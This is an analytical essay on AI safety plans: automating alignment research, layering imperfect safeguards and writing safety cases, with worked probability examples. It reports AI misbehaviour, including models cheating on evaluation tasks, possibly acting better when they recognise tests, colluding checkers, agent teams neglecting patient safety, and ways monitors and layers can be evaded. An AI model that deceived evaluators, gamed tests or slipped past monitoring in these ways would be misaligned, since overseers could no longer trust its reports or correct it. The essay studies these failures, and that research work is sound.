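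Correct results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming, and all relying on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to 0.1%. But suppose reviewers think there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless as evidence. Then the probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share an assumption that nobody has noticed, because they had the same training.

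Carlsmith replies that people have generally judged research well when experiments can test it, and that alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study, since they can run a model thousands of times and look inside it. He adds that the first step requires people to judge work at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than judging a superintelligence's work. He is less hopeful about research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing. Bowkis and colleagues accept that experiments help, but a safety assessment always includes some of this harder kind of judgement.

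Measurements of this kind of judgement are not encouraging. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, labelled with the preferences of experienced safety researchers. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, yet estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels only 77% of the time. According to *rTaste* (2026), AI judges reproduced these preferences little better than chance. Models also have trouble judging the results of finished experiments, which is easier than judging proposals. In the TasteVal transcripts, the best human experts first measured how much a score varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

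### Time, and what developers do with the results

AIs can do research fast and in large numbers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But these AIs also speed up capabilities research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecast of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. If it were right, and OpenAI had its automated researcher by March 2028, that researcher would have about eight months to do alignment research before superintelligence.

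A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thinks capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and a company can try again if its capabilities research fails. If this difference is inherent, no amount of effort on automating alignment will change it. Carlsmith accepts part of this argument. He replies that unreliable AI work also slows capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to make that work reliable, but he still thinks developers will need to hold back AI progress to make time.

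OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is evidence both for and against the last assumption. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused a major form of training on its latest models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. Between January and September, the working weeks spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, and by more weeks than in any other research area the company tracked.

When OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power it used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by its other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI was also responding to an actual break-in, whereas an AI-written paper warning that a future model might be dangerous would be much easier to ignore, especially if reviewers disagreed about it.

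### Five links at 70%

None of this evidence gives a precise probability for any of the assumptions. For illustration, if each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.7^5, or about 17%.

But one hidden fact could affect several of them. If ordinary training produces models that really try to do what people ask, the models are unlikely to sabotage their research, reviewers have fewer errors to catch, and the work takes less time. Suppose the alignment problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance for each assumption, or hard, with a 45% chance for each. Every assumption still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold becomes:

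0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.45^5 = 0.396

This is about 40%, more than twice the simple product. The common cause helps because it concentrates the failures in the hard case. One failure is enough to ruin the plan, so further failures in the same case don't lower its chance of success.

The cause may not affect all five assumptions, though. For example, knowing how difficult alignment is doesn't help much to predict whether a company will obey a warning. Some assumptions may even be less likely to hold when others do, because rapid progress makes it more likely that AI can do the research but leaves less time to do it.

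| How the five assumptions are related | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| All are independent | 17% |
| The difficulty of alignment affects all five | 40% |
| It affects three of them, and the other two are independent | 23% |
| Fast progress raises the first to 95% and lowers the chance of enough time to 45%, slow progress does the reverse, and the rest are independent | 15% |

The last row treats fast and slow progress as equally likely. Each assumption has a 70% chance in every row, so a forecaster needs to know why the assumptions might fail as well as how often. If a critic is right that one link is impossible, the plan fails even if the assumptions share a common cause. Someone who gives such a critic a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the 40% estimate, should give the plan a 20% chance of working.

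### Believing in the plan and choosing to pursue it

A person can expect the plan to fail and still think it deserves a lot of work, because that choice depends on the alternatives. Carlsmith considers several and thinks it would be unwise to count on any of them. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or advanced AI might be a long way off, but nobody can make either happen. Governments might agree to a long pause, or AI might help scientists copy human brains onto computers so that the copies could do the research quickly. Transformer replies that the only available plan is not necessarily a good one.

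The plan's chance of success also overstates how much it helps, because nearly all of the 40% comes from the easy case, where other efforts might have succeeded anyway. If those efforts would succeed 60% of the time when alignment is easy and 5% of the time when it is hard, their average is 32.5%. Adding the plan raises these figures to 91% and 7%, an average of 49%. The plan therefore improves humanity's chances by about 16 percentage points, which is still a large gain.

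Partial success also has some value, as tlevin argued about policy wins. Carlsmith expects that even AI that falls short of the best human researchers could produce evidence of danger that could persuade people to slow down. The AI's experiments could also improve other safeguards used alongside the plan.

Some links are cheap to test before anyone relies on the rest. Testing Claude Opus 5.5 on TasteVal cost about $12,000, at $282 an attempt, not counting the human experts. In the easy-or-hard example, learning that the first assumption holds raises the chance of full success from 40% to 57%, and learning that it fails saves the effort of going on. Such tests can also have drawbacks. In a discussion of *TASTE*, a critic objected that Anthropic could use it to train models with better research judgement in general, which would speed up capabilities as well. A defender of the test replied that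 progress on one kind of hard-to-check research may not carry over to others.

These arguments support doing the research, but not building a more dangerous system on the expectation that the research will make it safe. Building that system is a risk worth taking only if the research fully succeeds, so partial results and early tests that need few resources don't justify it.

Whether the developer would notice a failure then becomes crucial. Suppose that waiting gives a 50% chance of a good outcome, while going ahead has a 40% chance of full success. If the plan fails and the developer notices, it can stop and still have the 50% chance. If it does not notice, the result is catastrophe. Going ahead therefore gives a 70% chance of a good outcome if the developer notices every failure, but only 40% if it notices none. It must notice more than a third of failures to do better than waiting, or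 about 80% of them if the chance of full success is only 17%. Bowkis and colleagues worry specifically about failures that nobody notices.

Carlsmith agrees that people could use the plan as cover for dangerous AI development, and that it could make them complacent about the work humans still have to do. He wants to judge the idea separately from its misuse. That is fair when judging whether the plan could work, but a company deciding whether to announce or fund it should count the misuse among the plan's consequences.

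OpenAI says that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily make rapid self-improvement desirable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI described its progress. A company can pursue the plan and still ask for a slowdown, since more time makes the fourth assumption more likely to hold and gives reviewers longer to find mistakes. A company that cites the plan as a reason not to slow down needs far stronger evidence, because it is relying on all five assumptions at once.

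## A safety plan made of several imperfect methods

The plan to automate alignment research fails if any one of its assumptions is false. By contrast, developers also rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards at once so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. No single safeguard then has to be very reliable, provided the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason.

### The Swiss cheese model

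In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared a system's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

Reason was writing for doctors, and he wanted hospitals to ask why their safeguards had failed instead of whom to blame. He attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures occur when the people operating the system make mistakes or break rules. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as employing too few staff or installing alarms that nobody trusts, and they can go unnoticed for years.

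Active failures and latent conditions can both affect several layers of defense at once. At Chernobyl, in Reason's example, the operators switched off one safety system after another, so the layers did not fail separately. A staff shortage, a latent condition, can weaken every check that depends on people.

### Why AI developers adopted it

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge criticised the assumption that alignment has a single solution, so that humanity is safe if researchers find it and doomed if they don't. He pointed out that engineers add safety margins and spare supports so that a bridge stands even if parts of it break, rather than trying to make it indestructible. Computer security works in a similar way, although its designers face human attackers.

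Millidge grouped the available methods under three aims: giving an AI good goals, limiting its abilities, and containing it if its goals turn out to be bad. A method with a known weakness can still help if another method keeps the AI out of situations where that weakness matters. He therefore thought researchers should judge a method by how much safety it adds for the resources it takes, and by how often it would fail at the same time as the others, rather than reject it just because it could fail.

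OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles because no single measure is likely to be enough. OpenAI borrowed the approach from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* summarises an October 2025 livestream in which OpenAI described five layers of safety, from what the model fundamentally cares about to the system around it. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards on the same principle. The new safeguards monitor whole sequences of actions, since steps that look acceptable individually can add up to harm.

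*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies the idea to misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, developers would train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, and limit dangerous abilities to approved users. To guard against misalignment, they would first try to train a model with the right aims. In case that fails, they would also treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and watching what it does. Shah and colleagues want the people who attack the safeguards in tests to work separately from the people who build them, so that the two groups are less likely to share a blind spot.

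Some researchers hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would provide one very reliable safeguard, because a deceptive AI should find it harder to fake its thoughts than its behaviour. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and reviewed Carlsmith's report, used to agree. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that the tools make errors, and that researchers who find no sign of deception can never be sure they didn't miss it. He doubts that current approaches can make any method highly reliable against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

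Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer, because its errors should differ from those of tests that look only at what a model says and does. Such tests include reading the model's written reasoning, setting traps for it, and questioning many copies to look for inconsistencies. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described how his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to methods it could test on current ones.

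### How much protection the layers add

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the machine learning researcher Florian Mai examine how far different alignment methods share weaknesses. They start with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the methods fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and using ten is no safer than using one.

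Real methods probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a developer has five methods that each fail 30% of the time. If they are independent, they all fail together 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. But the failure rate may depend on how hard advanced AI is to control. Suppose it is equally likely that every method fails 5% of the time or that every method fails 55% of the time. Each method still fails 30% of the time on average, but the chance that all five fail becomes:

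0.5 × 0.05^5 + 0.5 × 0.55^5 = 0.025

The result is 2.5%, about ten times as high, and almost all of it comes from the hard case. A common cause improved the five-link research plan's chances by concentrating the failures, but here the same concentration makes harm more likely.

| Number of methods | All fail, if independent | All fail, if they share the same difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
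| 2 | 9% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.13% |

In the last column, each extra method still helps, but less than you would expect from its own failure rate. Once several methods have failed, the developer is almost certainly in the hard case, where the next method fails 55% of the time.

Multiplying failure rates also assumes that each method could prevent the harm by itself, which many cannot. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents, defends layers as "complementary" because each covers a different kind of failure. For example, a check on an agent's actions cannot fully undo the effect of false information that someone fed the agent earlier. This is a good reason to have both safeguards, but neither can replace the other. If five threats all arise and each has only one safeguard, which independently fails 30% of the time, the chance that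 at least one threat gets through is 83%. A developer who counts five layers therefore needs to know how many of them protect against the same threat.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai chose seven conditions that could defeat many different alignment techniques:

- **Cost.** Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability jumps.** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
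- **Early deception.** Models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- **Collusion.** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Hard evaluation.** Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation.** A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

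They then judged whether each condition gives each of seven techniques a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | All except cost |
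| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | All except early deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress it | Early deception, bad generalisation |
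| Scientist AI | Researchers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats | Cost, bad generalisation |

The judgements come from short arguments about how each technique works. Cost is not a problem for human feedback because companies already use it to make their products more helpful and less offensive. Collusion is not a problem either, because no second AI does the rating. But people cannot reliably rate work far beyond their own abilities, so human feedback could fail with a very capable model. Debate helps people judge such work, but only up to a point. Dung and Mai compare a person judging superintelligent debaters to a gorilla judging a debate between humans.

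Scientist AI avoids early deception because a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone. But it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt companies to build something else. Iterated amplification takes a lot of human work because a person has to split up every task.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheap techniques that fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. In Dung and Mai's analysis, each of the five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two, so adding them would not protect against any of those conditions.

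The published version repeats three inconsistencies from the October 2025 preprint. Its table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the text says both could affect it. The table marks capability jumps as unclear for Scientist AI, while the text calls them a failure mode. One passage says representation engineering is prone only to early deception, although the table and the detailed analysis add bad generalisation. These inconsistencies don't change the result for the three cheap techniques, but iterated amplification looks considerably weaker in the text than in the table.

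These are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements, and they call them exploratory and highly uncertain. They did not estimate how likely each condition is or how often it would defeat a technique. The number of shared weaknesses therefore doesn't show how risky a plan is, since one can be enough to ruin it and five matter little if all are very unlikely. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm from a badly aligned model, which form Google DeepMind's second line of defence, so their result applies only to training methods.

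Companies have not published a more thorough analysis. The science journalism site Foom reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI say they intend to use defence in depth for their most advanced systems. Dung told Foom he was surprised and concerned that two academics had to be the ones to ask whether the methods were independent.

### Combining debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. Early deception could make representation engineering fail, but debate might prevent that deception. Representation engineering might still work if debate failed because of capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment or the difficulty of evaluation. Bad generalisation is the only condition that could clearly make both fail.

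To estimate how much such a pair might add, we can leave out cost and assume that each of the other six conditions has an independent 20% chance of occurring. We also assume that a technique always fails if any condition in its row occurs, and otherwise works.

| Techniques in use | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | 67% |
| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation | 67% |
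| Debate | 67% |
| Representation engineering | 36% |
| Debate and representation engineering | 29% |

The three cheap techniques together are no better than human feedback alone. Debate and representation engineering together do much better, but adding debate to representation engineering lowers the risk by only seven percentage points, to 29%. Bad generalisation defeats both techniques and accounts for 20 of those 29 points. Methods with different weaknesses can also fail together. The other nine points come from cases in which early deception defeats representation engineering while a different condition defeats debate.

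Representation engineering and Scientist AI would make a stronger pair on these assumptions. They would fail together about 7% of the time if capability jumps can defeat Scientist AI but collusion cannot. Cost differs from the other conditions because a second technique does not reduce the cost of the first, so adding layers can only raise the total. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop Scientist AI because they face less commercial pressure.

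Nobody yet knows whether debate and representation engineering are compatible. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained by debate. Researchers can apply representation engineering to an existing model, but debate would have to influence the model early enough to stop it from becoming deceptive. If representation engineering works only when debate has already prevented deception, then the two methods form a chain in which both must succeed to protect against early deception.

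### How often safeguards fail together

Researchers can measure joint failure directly for some simpler safeguards. An AI agent with access to a company's computers could delete a database or publish a password, so developers often check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared 174 fixed rules, which check an action's text for suspicious patterns, with four AI models acting as judges. The rules and judges assessed 1,119 actions, including 560 that they should have blocked.

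| Safeguards | Missed by each alone | Both should miss, if independent | Both did miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two AI judges missed the same dangerous actions almost five times as often as independent judges would have. The rules and a judge came very close to independence, although the rules were less accurate than the judge they replaced. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

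equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules and a judge to about two. By the same formula, the five methods that share a difficulty in the earlier example are equivalent to about three independent ones.

Using judges from different companies helped little, perhaps partly because some actions are hard for any model to assess. Yang estimates that this shared difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the measure, and finds no clear evidence of any other shared cause.

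A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. New rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Yang also tried adding either the original rules or the fourth judge to each possible group of three. In total, the rules caught 86 actions that a group had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. Those totals count an action as missed if a safeguard referred it to a human. If the human always stopped such actions, the rules would have caught 31 and the fourth judge 21.

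The rules had an advantage in this comparison because their developers had used some of the same actions to improve them. On an unfamiliar set, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Yang also saw too few joint failures to prove that the rules and judges are independent. No attacker was trying to get past them, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a different set of safeguards under attack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They found that estimates from testing each safeguard separately understated both how much the full set let through and how often it refused harmless requests.

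### When more checkers check less

The calculations so far assume that adding a safeguard leaves the others as reliable as before. Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest this assumption can be wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that used the same model.

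With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the share single agents caught. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the two weakest models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, while the others' were between 12 and 17.

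The sepsis teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they discovered it. Agents tended to stay within their own part of the job and to treat failures elsewhere as somebody else's responsibility. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but for much less of the gap in the news task.

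Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for the team.

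The experiments used only Claude models, and the two goals were in conflict, so some of the gap may reflect a different compromise between safety and cost. Still, they show one way extra checkers can weaken a plan. Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of errors. Two independent reviewers who work just as hard would together miss only 9%. But if each relies on the other and misses 60%, together they miss 36%, which is more than the single reviewer missed. In this example, two reviewers are better than one only if each misses less than about 55%.

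### Objections to layering

Critics also object that layering splits effort. Suppose a developer has the resources to develop either one method that fails 1% of the time or three that each fail 20% of the time. If the three are independent, they all fail together 0.8% of the time, which is slightly better. But a 1% chance of some event that defeats all three raises their joint failure rate to about 1.8%, which makes the single method the better choice.

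Defenders reply that the first few researchers on a method usually each achieve more than the hundredth, and that different methods can use people with different skills. A developer may also be too confident in the strong method. If there is a 10% chance that it rests on a mistake and does nothing, its real failure rate is about 11%. With a second, unrelated method that fails half the time, the chance that both fail is about 5.5%.

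In the Swiss cheese model, a system can be made safer by plugging a hole in a slice or by adding another slice. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) asked 85 health-care professionals who knew the model how to make a system safer. They could choose several answers, and 89% chose plugging a hole, while 32% chose adding a slice. Both answers are correct, but the model doesn't determine which is better. That depends on the resources each requires and on whether the new slice would have holes in the same places as the existing slices.

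Layers can also create false confidence. A company that multiplies the five failure rates of 30% will believe its risk is 0.24% when it may be 2.5%. If its limit is 0.5%, it will release a system it should have held back. This is a reason to test safeguards together, as Yang did, rather than to remove them. But nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI that might take over, so for the most serious risks, people will still have to rely partly on judgement to estimate how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

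Harm gets through only if every layer misses it, but adding layers also increases false alarms, because any one of them can block a harmless request. Five independent layers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests block almost 10% together. Layers can also interfere with one another. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's alarms to train a model, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, which would make the monitor less effective.

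The most serious objection to layering imperfect methods is that an intelligent adversary will search for a way through them. The Swiss cheese model, as Perneger notes, draws attention to holes lining up by chance rather than to deliberate action. A commenter compared weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank, and one critic of layering argues that no number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a government's best hackers.

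Even a weaker attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.24% chance of getting past all five layers, 100 attempts have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. But failed attempts can alert the defenders. If they notice half of the failures and shut the attacker down the first time they notice one, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 0.5%. A layer that raises an alarm can therefore be valuable even if it rarely stops an attack by itself.

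Millidge similarly replied that a misaligned AI would not know exactly which safeguards it faced and could not easily find out without setting off alarms. Safeguards that limit its abilities would also make it worse at defeating the others. This is plausible if the AI is not much more capable than the people watching it and they keep the safeguards secret, but less plausible if it has read the published research on them or helped to build them.

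Some critics also fear that researchers will keep adding small safeguards because the central problem, giving a superintelligent AI the right aims, seems too hard. Nanda agrees that combining imperfect methods may not be reliable against superintelligence. He defends the approach mainly for the powerful but weaker systems that will come first, which could be very dangerous but should be much easier to control. For superintelligence, he sees three options: not building it, using those earlier systems to find better methods, or taking the risk without fully reliable safeguards.

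## Arguing in writing that a system is safe

Someone must decide whether a system's safeguards are good enough, however many it has. In industries such as nuclear power, developers support that decision with a structured written document called a safety case. It argues, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safety case is structured like a tree. The top is the main claim, for example that the barrier at a railway crossing will be down whenever a train passes. The sub-claims below it rest on further claims or on evidence such as test results.

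Some sub-claims form a chain, and the main claim fails if any of them is false. The sensor must detect the train, the motor must lower the barrier and the power must stay on. In other cases, several arguments support the same claim. Engineers might say that the sensor works because it detected the train in 5,000 trial runs and because a mathematical check of its software found no errors. Without the trial runs, the claim would be weaker but would still have some support. A diagram may show both kinds of branch the same way, so a reader has to ask at each one what would happen if a sub-claim were false.

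### Testing and proof as two legs

Engineers call separate lines of argument for the same claim "legs". *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) studies how diversity among the legs affects confidence in the claim. Their *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* compares using diverse arguments to the saying that two heads are better than one. Engineers had already applied the same principle when building systems with differently designed backups.

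A second leg is attractive partly because testing is slow. Suppose the claim is that an emergency shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If every failure rate is considered equally likely before testing, it takes 4,602 tests without a failure to become 99% confident in the claim. A claim of less than one failure in a million demands would take about 4.6 million tests.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a safety case with two legs, testing and verification. In the testing leg, the system responds to thousands of simulated demands, and a checker decides whether each response is correct. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the system meets its written specification.

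The checker in one leg may be faulty, and the specification in the other may be wrong. These doubts are probably linked, because people who misunderstand what the system should do can make the same mistake in both. The model makes the worst-case assumptions that a faulty checker passes every response and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. Littlewood and Wright then calculate how much doubt remains when both legs succeed.

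In the most encouraging example, verification alone and testing alone each leave a 12% doubt about the claim, and using both leaves 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

Even the 4.5% is more favourable than it looks. Littlewood and Wright describe the two doubts as positively linked, but the probabilities they print make a faulty checker less likely when the specification is wrong. Their formula gives quite different results if a wrong specification makes a faulty checker more likely. In every row below, the specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the checker a 50% chance of being faulty.

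| Chance that the checker is faulty if the specification is wrong | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (the published example) | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 50% (no link) | 12% | 13% | 6.9% |
| 71% | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

In another of their examples, the doubts are positively linked. Testing alone leaves a 7.4% doubt, and adding verification reduces it only to 6.2%. If the link is strong enough, adding verification increases the doubt.

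### When good news lowers confidence

A flawless test record can suggest that the test is faulty. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a careful team built a system, in which case the system fails once in 2,000 uses and the checker works. Otherwise, a careless team built it, the system fails once in 100 uses, and the checker never reports a failure.

The system now passes 10,000 tests in a row. A careful team's system should have failed about five times, and had only a 0.67% chance of a perfect record. A careless team's system was certain to get one. The odds that the team was careful are therefore:

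(0.99 × 0.0067) : (0.01 × 1), or about 0.67 to 1

The engineer's confidence falls from 99% to 40%. Three recorded failures would have been more reassuring, because they would have shown that the checker works. The same problem arose with the unanimous witnesses in a biased police line-up.

Littlewood and Wright give an example in which 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 67%. The starting beliefs imply that a system built to a correct specification would fail about seven times in that many tests, so seeing no failures raises the probability that the checker is faulty from 0.6% to 47%.

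A second leg can also lower confidence when each leg supports the claim by itself. In another example, 10,006 clean tests alone raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, but together they raise it only to 96.7%. The expert in this example thinks that only about 1% of such systems are fault-free. Hardly any others would pass verification against a correct specification, but any system would pass against a wrong one. Passing is therefore about 90 times as probable if the specification is wrong, and it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

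Two successful arguments can be less convincing together than one of them alone. Safeguards differ in this respect, because a system that works whenever either of two safeguards works is at least as reliable as the better one.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in these examples look unrealistic, and they take no position on how often real experts would hold such beliefs. The effect of the clean tests also depends on the claim. If the claim is that the system never fails, clean tests cannot count against it, because a perfect system always passes:

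P(perfect given clean tests) = P(perfect) / P(clean tests)

The denominator is a probability, so it is at most 1 and the result is never lower than the starting probability. For the more common claim that failures are rare, engineers can protect themselves by planting known faults and seeing whether the checker finds them.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

AI companies have started to write similar documents. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions by itself in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because "safety case" might imply that the company had met a preset risk limit, which they were not claiming.

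In February 2026 the company did the same for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* concludes that the risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". It considers eight ways this could happen, such as the model deliberately doing poor safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, or misleading a government that relies on it. The risk has to be low for all eight, so this part of the case is conjunctive.

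METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, judged separately whether each claim in the argument is right and whether Anthropic's reasoning supports it (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals | Agrees | Sufficient |
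| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Its limited abilities make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agrees | Significant issues |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees | Significant issues |

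Anthropic did not think that any of the first three claims was enough to rule out dangerous goals, and relied on all three together. The second and third claims form a chain, because a clean test result means little if the model could fool the tests. The three claims therefore amount to two lines of argument, one from how Anthropic trains its models and one from the tests. Both lines assume that dangerous goals would produce signs that people notice, since part of the argument about training is that earlier models showed no warning signs in use.

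Invented figures show how much the third claim matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training gave the model dangerous goals. The tests would catch a model with such goals 95% of the time if it could not hide them, and never if it could. If there is a 5% chance that it could hide them, a clean test result reduces the risk of dangerous goals from 5% to 0.5%. If that chance is 50%, the risk falls only to 2.7%.

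METR doubted the third claim for two main reasons. Opus 4.6 might recognise that artificial scenarios are tests and behave better in them. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour, so it might have missed something worse. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although the two counts were not directly comparable.

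The same doubt affected three of the eight routes to catastrophe: widespread poor work on safety research, corrupted training data and attempts to mislead governments. These are the only three for which Anthropic rated the model's lack of inclination to cause harm as strong protection, so a weakness in the tests would weaken all three arguments at once.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, but said in its summary of the review (METR, 2026) that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company deciding whether to release a model does not have it yet.

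In May, METR reviewed and accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. But METR (2026) would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, which included a small survey of staff. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in an important field.

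Anthropic published another report in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The new argument openly depends on the kind of claim METR had doubted, that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. Many of its other claims rely on the absence of signs of serious misalignment as evidence that the models are not seriously misaligned.

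Part of the August argument is a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, some of them would happen where Anthropic was watching, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then prevent serious harm. If each step were 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chain would have about a 66% chance of holding.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

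### Piling up arguments for a wanted conclusion

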